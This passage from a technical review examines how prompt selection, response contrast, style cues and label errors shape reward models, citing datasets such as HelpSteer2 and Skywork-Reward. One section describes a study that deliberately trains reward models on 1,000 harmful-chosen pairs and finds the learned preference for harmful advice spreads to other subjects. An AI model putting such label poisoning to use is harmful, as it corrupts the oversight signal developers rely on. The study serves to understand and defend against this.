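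Djuhera and colleagues then selected pairs from all five datasets by task type, prompt quality and a reward model's scores for the responses. Their mixture was 30% smaller than the best single dataset but did better on important benchmarks. Because they filtered on responses as well as prompts, the improvement doesn't isolate the effect of prompt selection.

### How developers select prompts

For HelpSteer2, Wang, Dong and colleagues started with prompts that ChatGPT users had shared, used software to group them into about 1,000 topics, and sampled equally from each topic. If 5,000 people had asked for help with a cover letter and 50 had asked about beekeeping, equal sampling would select about as many prompts about beekeeping as about cover letters.

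A language model then rated each prompt's complexity from 1 to 5. Wang, Dong and colleagues gave the highest level twice the weight of each other level when sampling, so about a third of the prompts should come from it. They wanted prompts with several requirements because assistants have to handle such requests in practice.

This otherwise broad selection left out code and languages other than English. A human-labelled dataset can have gaps like these because nobody suitable was available to label the pairs.

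HelpSteer2 has no prompts aimed specifically at safety or reasoning, but the classifier trained on it did unexpectedly well in both categories. The paper suggests that helpful responses tend to be safe, and that learning to recognise factual correctness carries over to reasoning.

The original HelpSteer had much narrower prompts than HelpSteer2, all from business tasks such as summarising a document or extracting information from it. The narrower prompts probably explain part of HelpSteer's much lower scores on Safety and Reasoning, but HelpSteer2 also has better responses and at least three annotators per response, compared with one for HelpSteer.

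*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024), the forerunner of Skywork-Reward-V2, instead combines existing datasets that serve different purposes. Its pairs, about 80,000 in total, come from four main sources.

| Source | Pairs | Share | Main contribution | Labels from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 59,539 | 72.6% | Maths, code and general requests | ArmoRM |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10.4% | Well-written responses with specific errors | GPT-4 |
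| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 8.8% | Ordinary conversation | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8.2% | Adversarial safety prompts | People |

Magpie is fully synthetic. Given only the opening of a conversation, Llama models wrote the user's prompt as well as the responses, and the reward model ArmoRM then scored the responses. Liu, Zeng and colleagues kept the 30% of maths and coding pairs with the highest average scores, but only the top 10% of everything else. As a result, maths makes up half of the selected Magpie pairs and more than a third of the whole collection.

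For safety, Liu, Zeng and colleagues kept only adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request or make a harmless one look suspicious, because an early version of their reward model already did well on straightforward ones. Adding all the adversarial pairs harmed the model's general judgement more than it improved safety. They then kept only the pairs that the early version had ranked correctly, which raised the safety scores with almost no loss elsewhere. The hardest prompts are therefore not always the most useful, and some pairs may be hard because the label is doubtful.

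To test the collection, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on it, on the unfiltered pairs from the same sources, and on a mixture of 700,000 pairs that another project, RLHFlow, had assembled.

| Training data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow mixture, 700,000 pairs | 98.0 | 67.3 | 89.4 | 93.0 | 86.9 |
| Unfiltered sources, 378,000 pairs | 94.6 | 84.5 | 91.5 | 96.5 | 91.8 |
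| Final selection, 80,000 pairs | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 | 92.5 |

Removing almost four-fifths of the pairs changed Safety and Reasoning scores by less than a point. The final selection beat the RLHFlow mixture by 5.6 points overall, and about nine-tenths of that lead came from Chat Hard. OffsetBias is the most likely reason, since its polished answers with hidden faults resemble the rejected responses in Chat Hard, but this is a guess without a run that leaves OffsetBias out.

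### When training prompts match the test too closely

A synthetic dataset can also contain prompts from the test itself. RewardBench's maintainers warned Liu, Zeng and colleagues that about 5,000 prompts in one part of Magpie might overlap with the benchmark. They suspected that the originals were in the training data of Llama 3.1 405B, which generated those prompts. The RLHFlow mixture had more overlap, with 15,349 prompts that shared at least seven consecutive words with a RewardBench prompt.

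Removing the overlapping Magpie pairs raised the overall score of the 8-billion-parameter model from 92.5 to 93.1 and that of the 27-billion-parameter model from 93.8 to 94.3. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs had preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's, in which case training on them would have been little help on the benchmark. The risk of contamination is still a good reason to use unpublished prompts, as Malik and colleagues did for most of RewardBench 2.

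A more serious problem is that covering a subject in the prompts doesn't ensure that a reward model learns to judge it. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward model led RewardBench in October 2024. But *J1* (2025), which presents another judge trained on synthetic pairs, reports that Skywork-Reward chose the correct answer in only 54.7% of PPE's correctness pairs. On the maths pairs it scored 46.2%, worse than guessing, despite all the maths in its training data.

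The largest J1 judge scored 72.9% on the same test after training on 22,000 synthetic pairs from WildChat and MATH prompts. Its starting model, Llama 3.3 70B, already scored 65.7%, so this is weak evidence that those prompts work better than Skywork-Reward's.

### Whether synthetic prompts lack diversity

Critics of synthetic data often object that language models write too narrow a range of prompts. To counter this, developers often tell the model to write as a particular person, such as a public relations manager or a retired engineer. *PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training set built this way, reports that removing these personas made the prompts substantially easier and less varied.

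Prompts generated from personas may still be less varied than those people write. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, compared two sets of persona-based prompts with two sets written by people. Repetitive text shrinks more when compressed, and the synthetic prompts shrank by factors of 2.84 and 3.20, compared with 2.47 and 2.58 for the human-written ones. The synthetic prompts were also less diverse by the study's other four measures.

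In a separate test, Kambhatla and colleagues found that a short persona such as "a PR manager" produced about as much variety in responses as a detailed one. Their measures mostly capture repeated wording, so they could miss differences in topic.

*BiasGRPO* (2026) uses the Vendi score to measure the range of meaning in preference data for reducing social bias. The score estimates how many groups of texts with distinct meanings a collection contains. A sample of 10,000 synthetic texts scored 126.7, which *BiasGRPO* treats as a sign of wide coverage, but this is 27% lower than the 174.1 for 10,000 comments written by people. The synthetic sample mixed prompts with responses, including some responses to human comments, so its score doesn't measure the range of machine-written prompts alone.

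Other measurements are more favourable to synthetic prompts. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates diversity as one minus the average similarity between pairs of prompts. Magpie's synthetic prompts scored 0.92, almost the same as WildChat's human prompts at 0.93.

This average can hide a lot of repetition, however. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 prompts consists of 100 unrelated prompts, each repeated 100 times. Only about 1% of the possible pairs are identical, so the diversity score is 0.99. The Vendi score would be 100, which describes the dataset much better. Two datasets with the same average similarity therefore may not cover the same number of subjects.

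Synthetic safety prompts can be more varied than existing collections. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) compares harmful scenarios written with personas to eight established datasets and finds that the synthetic scenarios are more varied than most of them. Personas increased variety for every model tested. The increase was considerable for GPT-4o, because without personas it often refused to write harmful material. A model's safety training can therefore reduce the variety of the prompts it writes for a safety dataset.

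The variety of synthetic prompts also depends on the instructions and on which model follows them. In a test on shopping searches, *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) reports that instructions about syntax increased variety most. Gemini 3.1 and Opus 4.6 responded with much more varied queries, while Qwen3 became more repetitive. Shopping searches are much shorter than most chatbot prompts, but the experiment gives reason not to treat all synthetic prompts as equally diverse.

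Developers can avoid much of the problem by having a model rewrite real texts. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) finds that a dataset rewritten to remove toxic language was slightly more diverse than the original, and much more diverse than conversations a model had invented from scratch. The range of subjects in the rewritten dataset came from the people who wrote the original texts.

People wrote nearly all the original prompts for both the constructed pairs and HelpSteer2, so the objection doesn't apply to that comparison. Any narrowness in the constructed set's prompts came from taking them from a single WildChat category. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues chose the reasoning category because they expected its prompts to be difficult. When they used the coding category instead, the judge scored lower on Chat Hard after training than before.

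## How the quality and contrast of responses shape what is learned

A reward model learns whatever tends to separate chosen from rejected responses, so it can learn the wrong thing even when the labels are correct. If the rejected responses are usually shorter, off-topic or from a weaker model, the reward model can rank the training pairs correctly using those differences alone and may never learn the quality the developers intended. Two datasets with the same prompts and equally accurate labels can therefore produce very different reward models.

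### When correctness and formatting go together

Suppose the chosen answer to the South African question names Cyril Ramaphosa under a bold heading, and the rejected answer names Jacob Zuma in plain text. Let the reward be a weighted sum of two features, correctness and formatting. The answers differ by 1 in formatting, which the model detects easily, but by only 0.5 in correctness, which it detects less reliably.

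Both weights start at 0, and each training step changes a weight in proportion to the difference in its feature, so the formatting weight grows twice as fast as the correctness weight. When the formatting weight reaches 2, the correctness weight is 1, and the gap between the rewards is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. The model then gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.92. The pull on the scores has dropped to 0.08, so further training on pairs like this one changes the weights very little.

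Suppose the two features conflict in a test pair. A user asks for the capital of Australia, and one response is "Canberra" in plain text while the other puts "Sydney" under a bold heading. Correctness adds 0.5 to a response's score and formatting adds 2, so the wrong answer scores 1.5 higher, and the model gives the right one only a 0.18 probability of being preferred. The model makes this mistake even though its training label was right.

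A better training pair would give both answers the same heading, so they would differ only in correctness and only the weight on correctness would grow. The gap at this point would be 0.5 and the pull 0.38, about five times as strong as for the original pair. The rejected answer would be a near miss, resembling the chosen one except for the fault that matters.

### Style and substance on RM-Bench

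*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example of this mistake. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but only lowered the reward to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its reward to 4.66.

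RM-Bench tests whether style affects a reward model's judgments by presenting right and wrong responses in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold type. In easy comparisons the right response has the more elaborate style, in normal ones the styles match, and in hard ones the wrong response is more elaborate. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three kinds of comparison.

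Style bias also occurs in reward models trained on human preferences. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, which learned from human comparisons, scored 92.2 on easy comparisons, 76.5 on normal ones and 47.8 on hard ones, where style favours the wrong response. The score on hard comparisons is slightly worse than guessing. ArmoRM, whose training data came at least partly from GPT-4, fell less steeply, from 80.4 on easy comparisons to 55.8 on hard ones.

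Nemotron and ArmoRM differ in size and training method, but Liu, Yao and colleagues also tested four reward models built from the same 13-billion-parameter assistant, each trained on 60,000 pairs.

| Training data | Labels from | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 |
| Stack Exchange | Users' votes | 86.7 | 60.3 | 23.7 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 69.2 | 61.4 | 49.7 |
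| Nectar | A judge model's rankings | 61.5 | 55.5 | 45.4 |

The model trained on Chatbot Arena votes chose the wrong response in 84.5% of the hard comparisons. Its accuracy was close to chance when the styles matched, so it had learned little except style. The model trained on Nectar's machine rankings had the smallest drop from easy to hard comparisons, but it was also weak on the easy ones. HH-RLHF, which is also human-labelled, led to almost as small a drop. These results show that human labels don't prevent a reward model from learning to rely on style. They don't show that people are more easily swayed by style than judge models, because the prompts and responses also differ between the datasets.

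A preference for style is sometimes reasonable, since a list can make instructions easier to follow and a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that people's judgements favour long and flattering responses. It also cites an experiment in which two methods of weakening the link between length and reward lowered overall accuracy, and failures more than doubled on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

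### Where the cues come from

A cue can have a large effect on a reward model even if it doesn't predict the label very well. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, in which most labels come from machines. When only one response contained a list or similar structure, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time. They also had a language model rewrite responses to add or remove structure while keeping the content as similar as possible. Reward models trained on the collection preferred the structured version in 89.5% of these tests.

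The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain the increase. A 65.5% chance of being chosen corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.655/0.345) = 0.64. If two responses are otherwise equal, a reward model that always adds 0.64 for structure will always prefer the structured one. A mild tendency in the training data can thus become a nearly fixed rule for such pairs.

People also preferred most of the structured versions, and the reward models' choices differed from theirs in only about 15% of cases. The models failed more clearly on jargon. When only one response in a training pair contained jargon, that response was chosen just 54.4% of the time, yet the models' choices differed from people's on more than half of the jargon tests. The models did about as badly on vague answers that made many general claims instead of a few specific ones.

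The models that write the responses can introduce cues too. Some datasets take every chosen response from one model and every rejected response from a weaker one. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derive how well a single cue then predicts the label. If the stronger model shows the cue in a share p₁ of its responses and the weaker one in a share p₂, the accuracy of a guess based only on the cue is

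accuracy = ½ + ½ |p₁ − p₂|

If the stronger model uses headings in 90% of its responses and the weaker one in 30%, headings alone identify the chosen response 80% of the time. Adding more pairs from the same two models does not change this figure. An average over the whole dataset can also hide the problem, because the stronger model may use more headings than the weaker one for maths and fewer for code. A reward model can then learn a separate shortcut for each subject.

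Drawing responses from many models weakens cues such as the number of headings, because the model that uses more headings sometimes gives the worse answer. Curci and colleagues tested this approach by training a small assistant with DPO. Data from many models, labelled by a judge, raised its average score on four tests by 4.80 points, while data from fixed pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 points.

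This seems to conflict with the result of Melikidze and colleagues, who compared ten datasets and got the best assistant from the one built with a fixed pair of Qwen models. More than half of that assistant's improvement came from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model grades the answers and may itself reward style. Curci and colleagues used no test of that kind. The results for reward models do not conflict, since the dataset from the fixed Qwen pair produced by far the weakest reward model.

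Developers can also add pairs designed to break the link between a cue and the label. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the response with the exaggerated cue was the rejected one. The reward models' average disagreement with people dropped from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their RewardBench scores held steady. Developers can also train on ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in style. A soft label of 0.5 teaches the model to give no credit for the difference in style. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) selects the ties expected to most reduce reliance on misleading cues.

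Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B shows how much improving the data can help. Trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, it scored 97.0 on easy comparisons, 95.0 on normal ones and 86.5 on hard ones. Language models and reward models did most of the filtering of its 26 million training pairs, and people checked only some of the first million or so. The scores don't show which part of this process reduced the bias.

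### Two ways to write a worse response

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues compared their usual constructed pairs, in which the rejected response answers an altered instruction, with pairs in which a language model writes a bad answer to the original instruction. They trained a judge on each kind of pair, using the same reasoning prompts.

The judge trained on altered instructions scored 83.8 on RewardBench, and the one trained on deliberately bad answers scored 80.7. The starting model scored 75.4, so the cruder method, using deliberately bad answers, produced nearly two-thirds as much improvement as altering instructions. The 3.1-point difference between the judges is unlikely to be chance, since other first-round judges trained on altered instructions scored 83.5 and 83.9.

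This is probably because a deliberately bad answer often looks bad. A judge can reject a careless or obviously unhelpful answer without comparing it with the request. A good answer to a similar but different instruction is fluent and may be entirely accurate, so the judge has to check it against what the user asked for.

But RewardBench favours this method, because about half of the Chat Hard pairs are built the same way. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues report only an overall score for the deliberately bad answers. That score averages four categories, so a 12.4-point difference on Chat Hard alone would account for the whole gap in overall scores. The experiment is good evidence that the kind of fault matters, but weak evidence that altered instructions teach a judge more about safety or reasoning.

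### Measuring how much two responses differ

Shen, Sharma and Qin measured contrast in their four datasets by calculating the cosine similarity of the two responses in each pair, a measure of how close their meanings are. Identical texts score 1, and unrelated ones score much lower. HH-RLHF has many more similar pairs than UltraFeedback, which fits how the datasets were made. The responses in HH-RLHF came from a single family of models, while those in UltraFeedback came from 17 very different models.

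The paper compared reward models trained only on response pairs with a similarity below 0.8, which it calls "high information", with models trained on random samples of the same size. The choice made little difference for starting models with a billion parameters or more. The 350-million-parameter model often did better with the high-contrast pairs, perhaps because it couldn't detect subtler differences.

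This is a reason not to assume that more contrast is always better, but the similarity measure has a serious limitation. Two good poems on the same subject may have little in common, while a working program and a copy with one wrong symbol would have a similarity close to 1. Selecting pairs with a similarity below 0.8 would keep the poems and discard the programs, although a reward model needs pairs like the programs for Reasoning. Shen, Sharma and Qin also measured the effect of contrast on unseen pairs from the same datasets, so their result doesn't show how contrast affects each RewardBench category.

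### Choosing which responses to compare

Melikidze and colleagues instead select pairs by how far apart the responses seem to be in quality. In their system, ActiveUltraFeedback, 30 models respond to each prompt, and 20 small networks attached to an existing reward model estimate each response's reward. The average of these estimates is the predicted reward, and their spread indicates its uncertainty. The system picks two responses for a judge model to score and adds the labelled pair to the dataset. It retrains the small networks after every 64 prompts.

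One of their two new selection methods, DeltaUCB, picks the pair of responses whose rewards could plausibly differ the most. Suppose response A has an estimated reward between 1.5 and 2.5, B between −1.5 and 2.5, and C between −0.5 and 0.5. The gap could be as large as 3 between A and C and 4 between A and B, so DeltaUCB picks A and B, even though C has a lower average estimate than B. The other method, DRTS, draws a random value from each response's range and takes the response with the highest value. It then draws new values and takes the response with the lowest.

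The table compares these methods with five others on the UltraFeedback prompts. The judge scored responses from 1 to 5. The last column shows how many points the trained reward model gained on RewardBench 2, from a starting score of 29.0.

| How the pair is selected | Average chosen score | Average rejected score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 4.71 | 2.11 | 33.9 |
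| Best and worst of all 30, by the judge | 4.93 | 1.61 | 31.8 |
| Likely best and likely worst (DRTS) | 4.75 | 1.97 | 31.2 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 3.67 | 3.16 | 29.7 |
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 27.8 |
| Two likely best responses | 4.86 | 4.58 | 22.4 |
| Fixed Qwen pair | 4.55 | 2.92 | 10.0 |

The methods with the widest quality gaps between responses perform best, and comparing two excellent responses works poorly. The judge then has to choose between near equals, so its labels are probably less reliable. Near misses avoid this problem when the fault is known in advance. But a wide gap isn't enough, since the fixed Qwen pair has a wider gap than random selection and a much smaller gain. A wide gap isn't essential either, since the most uncertain comparisons have a gap of only half a point and do at least as well as random pairs.

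The advantage of the two new methods is less certain than it appears in the table. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the process with five random seeds, the average gain was 28.2 points for DeltaUCB and 27.7 for DRTS, almost the same as the single result for random selection. They had also chosen settings partly by RewardBench 2 scores, which may have inflated the figures in the table. However, DeltaUCB beat random selection by 2.3 to 6.1 points on all four sets of prompts they tried, and the fixed Qwen pair came last on each.

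The new methods reduce labelling because they need judge scores for only two responses per prompt, whereas using the judge to find the best and worst responses requires scoring all 30.

### When responses go stale

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues argue that human preference data becomes outdated as models improve, because people judged the responses of older, weaker models. The labels may still be right, but newer models make fewer of the faults they penalise. Learning to reject rambling or ungrammatical answers does little to help a reward model compare two fluent ones. Developers can construct new pairs from the same prompts, but they can't transfer a human label to new responses.

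The age of the responses may matter less than this argument suggests. Melikidze and colleagues applied UltraFeedback's selection rule to responses from their newer models, using a newer judge. A reward model trained on the resulting pairs gained 28.7 points on RewardBench 2, compared with 29.5 for one trained on the original 2023 pairs. They estimate that differences of less than 2 points are not meaningful.

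Using only the strongest current models can reduce the gains from preference data. When Melikidze and colleagues limited DRTS to the 15 largest models in their pool, the resulting assistant improved by 1.7 points, compared with 11.2 for the full pool. The 15 smallest models gave 7.3 points, and the five largest combined with the five smallest gave 9.0. These results suggest that a dataset needs new responses to stay relevant and weaker ones to preserve contrast, but they come from training assistants with DPO, so the effect on a reward model could differ.

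### Which categories need near misses

Reward models trained on pairs with crude quality differences can still do well in RewardBench's Chat category, because most of its pairs also set a strong model's response against a weak model's. This reflects the test's design more than the nature of conversation. The first Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 95.8 on RewardBench's Chat but averaged only 69.5 on RM-Bench's chat pairs, which contain planted factual errors.

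Crude contrast also works well in Safety, where a refusal and a set of harmful instructions differ in substance as well as style. The same Skywork model averaged 95.7 on RM-Bench's safety pairs, but scored only 28.4 in maths and 30.7 in code on hard comparisons. The safety score may overstate the model's ability, however. In 284 of the 441 safety pairs, GPT-4o wrote the refusal and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answer, so a reward model could get some of them right by recognising the author. Mixing models in safety training data can create the same shortcut. Crude contrast is also unlikely to teach a reward model to distinguish harmful requests from those that deserve an answer, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game.

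RewardBench 2 divides instruction-following into two very different domains. Focus tests whether a response stays on the subject, and Precise Instruction Following tests whether it obeys an exact constraint. *UNMASK* (2026), which searches datasets for surface cues that predict the label, found that length and formatting were the dominant cues in Focus, while none of 95 candidate cues was significant in Precise Instruction Following.

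Reward models trained on UltraFeedback fit this pattern. In five runs by Melikidze and colleagues, the average gain was 49.5 points on Focus and 45.3 on Safety, but only 14.5 on Math and about 10 on Precise Instruction Following. Reward models seem to learn little about exact constraints or correct calculations from responses by models of very different strength, though UltraFeedback's prompts and labelling errors could also contribute to the difference between categories.

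Preference data for reasoning needs rejected responses that are almost correct. One RM-Bench task is to write a Python function that rounds to the nearest whole number and rounds halves away from zero, so 14.5 should become 15. The rejected program uses Python's built-in rounding, which fails only on halfway cases such as 14.5, which it rounds to 14. A detailed version of the rejected response also falsely says that the program meets the requirement.

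To do well on Chat Hard, a judge needs training pairs in which the rejected response answers a question close to the one asked. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues constructed such pairs by using a response to an altered instruction as the rejected one. That response can be entirely correct for the altered instruction, so a judge can often find the better response without checking any reasoning. This may be why five rounds of training on these pairs raised Chat Hard scores far more than Reasoning scores.

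## Random and systematic errors in preference labels

Two datasets with the same prompts and responses can still contain different kinds of label error. An annotator who accidentally clicks the wrong button on one pair in ten produces random label error, which is unrelated to the content. A judge model that always picks the longer proof produces systematic label error, which recurs on the same kind of prompt or response. Random errors do surprisingly little harm to reward models, but systematic errors do a lot, so a labeller's overall error rate is a poor guide to how useful the labels are.

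### What random errors do to a reward

Suppose people would prefer response A to response B with probability p, and a fault in the labelling flips each label with probability ε, whatever the pair. A label favours A if it did so originally and didn't flip, which has probability (1 − ε)p, or if it originally favoured B and flipped, which has probability ε(1 − p). Adding the two gives

p_noisy = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

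and subtracting one half from both sides gives

p_noisy − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

If ε is below one half, 1 − 2ε is positive, so the noisy probability stays on the same side of one half as the true one. For example, with p = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, the noisy probability is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62.

With enough data, a Bradley–Terry model sets the reward gap between responses A and B to ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that A is labeled as the better response. If p is 0.8 and 30% of the labels are then flipped at random, p falls to 0.62 and the gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49. The reward model still ranks A above B, so in the ideal case it could learn from these labels and lose no accuracy on a benchmark.

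The errors affect the size of the reward gap more than the ranking, especially for clear preferences. If people prefer A 99% of the time, the same errors shrink the gap from 4.60 to 0.83, not much larger than the 0.49 for the milder preference. This could matter in reinforcement learning, which uses the size of the reward as well as the ranking.

Random errors also make each label less informative. When a preference is close and a fraction ε of labels are wrong, finding the right order takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as it would without errors, for the same confidence. This is 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10%, 6.25 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so errors average out across pairs. A wrong label on one recipe question and a right one on another partly cancel because the reward model uses many of the same features to judge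 both.

### When a judge errs on one kind of prompt

Suppose a tenth of the pairs are mathematical proofs, and the judge gets 70% of those wrong but only 5% of everything else. Its overall error rate is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 11.5%, much lower than the 30% in the previous example. For the proofs, however, ε is 0.7. A true preference of 0.8 becomes 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38, and the reward gap becomes −0.49. The reward model learns to give the worse proof a higher reward, and more labels from the same judge make this outcome more certain.

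This reversal happens only if the reward model can tell proofs from other text. Otherwise, the judge's mistakes would act like random errors spread over the whole dataset. A language model recognises a proof easily, but it may not recognise the questions on which a judge's knowledge is out of date. The harm from a judge's errors about refusals or correctness therefore depends on whether those errors cluster in a way the reward model can detect.

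### Flipping labels on purpose

Shen, Sharma and Qin simulated random errors by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in part of each of four datasets. They report that performance was unaffected until 30 to 40% of the labels were flipped, both on unseen pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench.

With 30% of labels flipped, reward models kept 92 to 95% of their best accuracy on UltraFeedback and the Chatbot Arena votes, 85 to 94% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 79 to 93% on HH-RLHF. These percentages understate the damage because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a model's best accuracy was 70%, keeping 95% of it would leave 66.5%, but keeping 79% would leave about 55%, little better than guessing.

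As the formula predicts, the reward models' probabilities moved toward 0.5 instead of reversing. They moved fastest for HH-RLHF and the Arena votes, and Shen, Sharma and Qin suspect that HH-RLHF had more wrong labels to begin with. New errors compound existing ones, so if 20% of labels are already wrong and researchers flip 30% at random, the factor 1 − 2ε becomes 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, equivalent to a single error rate of 38%.

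*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) also flipped labels in HH-RLHF, but measured the average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses as well as accuracy. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the accuracy of a reward model built from the 86-million-parameter DeBERTa by only 0.9 points, but the model's average gap halved when about 16% were flipped. For a larger model built from Gemma 2 2B, the gap halved at about 33%. The formula implies that the gap should halve by 25% at the latest, so the larger model's gap shrank more slowly than predicted, perhaps because one pass through the data doesn't produce the ideal fit.

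With 10% of labels flipped, the DeBERTa model disagreed with the version trained on the original labels on 11% of test pairs, but its accuracy changed little because most of these changes cancelled out. The model also relied more on length when 30% of labels were flipped, with the correlation between response length and reward rising from 0.16 to 0.29. Random errors can therefore strengthen a systematic bias, because a surface feature such as length is easier to learn from noisy labels than a subtler quality.

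The damage from wrong labels depends more on which pairs are mislabelled than on how many. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, both models lost almost all of what they had learned. Flipping the 30% with the largest gaps did far less damage. Labellers probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs too, but those mistakes are probably less harmful than Wu's flips, because an unsure labeller would get only about half of the close pairs wrong, whereas Wu flipped every label in the group.

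Wu then used the damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the choices with the undamaged model. The improvement over a random choice shrank as the share of flipped labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. But every damaged model gave its own choices higher scores as the number of candidates increased, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress.

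One experiment tested for choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has swapped one's choice. Fifty people picked the better of two responses, and on a fifth of the trials the next page presented the other response as their choice. They missed 91% of the swaps. This suggests that many preference labels reflect weak preferences, but it doesn't show that the labels are wrong, because preference datasets record the original choice.

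The participants also agreed with HH-RLHF's labels only 56.1% of the time, less than the 63% that Anthropic's researchers had found for themselves. If two labellers make independent errors at the same rate ε, they agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². Agreement of 63% corresponds to an error rate of about 25%, and 56.1% to about 33%. Both error rates are well below 50%, which helps explain how such inconsistent labels can still train a useful reward model. But some of the disagreement must reflect differences in taste, so the true error rates are probably lower.

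### How far a consistent error can spread

Consistently wrong labels on one subject can affect a reward model's judgement on others. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) further trained two 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 models on 1,000 pairs of either medical or financial advice. In every pair, the harmful response was marked as chosen.

In one pair, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure, which came with a fever. The chosen response says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department. The rejected one says a medical professional should see the child that day. Puri and Prakash matched the chosen and rejected responses for length and cautious wording, so a reward model couldn't easily separate them by style.

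The test set contained 799 pairs written by a different language model and covered eight kinds of advice. Before the extra training, the Llama-based model never preferred the harmful response. After training on medical advice, it preferred the harmful response in 86% of pairs from the other seven kinds, which included law, sport and home repairs. After training on financial advice, the figure was 97%. Another version was trained on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the politer one was marked as chosen. It preferred the harmful response in 9.5% of all test pairs, so the harmful labels caused most of the change.

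The Llama-based model's score on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, was only a weak warning sign. It fell from 83.8 to 78.5 after the medical training, still slightly above the unmodified Qwen-based model's 77.9. The Llama-based model's Safety score fell from 96.3 to 85.3, so it still ranked most responses in that category correctly. It had apparently learned to prefer harmful advice but not every kind of harm.

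The reversal happened in two stages. Before the extra training, sound advice scored on average 37 points higher than harmful advice. Ten steps into the 63-step training, sound advice led by only about eight or nine points. By the end, harmful advice led by about three points. Politeness training also shrank the gap, to three points, but did not reverse it. Narrow training of any kind seems to bring the rewards closer together, after which a small further shift from consistently wrong labels is enough to reverse the order.

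This is strong evidence that a consistent error can spread across subjects, but it doesn't show that 1,000 wrong labels would ruin a large dataset. Every label about harm in this last stage of training was wrong, whereas a mixed dataset would also have correct labels on similar pairs to counteract the wrong ones. The danger is greater for developers who add a narrow synthetic dataset at the end of training. Puri and Prakash didn't train an assistant with the reversed models, so the effect on an assistant is still unknown.

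### Agreement on objective and subjective pairs

The error rates of real labellers are hard to measure because doing so requires trustworthy reference labels. For their reference, Liu, Zeng and colleagues used labels that their annotators had verified with search engines and AI assistants. They compared several ways of labelling the same pairs, separating objective choices from subjective ones on which people might reasonably differ. The figures show how often each method agreed with the reference labels, as a percentage.

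| Labeller | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75 | 63 |
| People without AI tools | 81 | 76 |
| Language models with human curation | 87 | 77 |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93 | 84 |

If all the disagreements were random errors, they would pull preference probabilities toward one half but not reverse any preference, for any of these labellers. With the language models' labels, a probability's distance from one half would shrink to 50% of its true size on objective pairs and 26% on subjective pairs. With labels from people without AI tools, it would shrink to 62% and 52%, respectively.

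The language models trail people by 6 points on objective pairs and by 13 on subjective ones. These results don't fit well with the idea that machine labels fail mainly on reasoning, which predicts a larger gap on objective pairs. The objective pairs include many factual questions as well as maths and code, so the average could hide a weakness in reasoning. But Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that language models were more reliable than annotators on maths and code in their own annotation work, though they give no separate figures for this.

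The AI assistants used to produce the reference labels may also have biased the comparison in favor of other language models, particularly on objective pairs, and made people working without such tools seem less accurate than they are. On subjective pairs, a disagreement may just reflect a difference in taste, which RewardBench mostly doesn't test.

Low agreement between judges and people can't directly explain the most persistent Reasoning gap, the one between constructed pairs and HelpSteer2, because no judge chose the labels of the constructed pairs.

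Liu, Zeng and colleagues also found evidence of labels that were wrong more often than right. Their filters had discarded 14 million of 40 million existing pairs. Reversing the labels on discarded pairs and adding those pairs to the training data raised the average score of their 8-billion-parameter model across seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing labels should help only if more than half of them were wrong. Because the filters had selected these pairs as suspect, the result is weak evidence of the error rate in the data as a whole. But it does show that existing collections contain clusters of wrong labels, which more data of the same kind wouldn't correct.

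### Judges that favour their own answers

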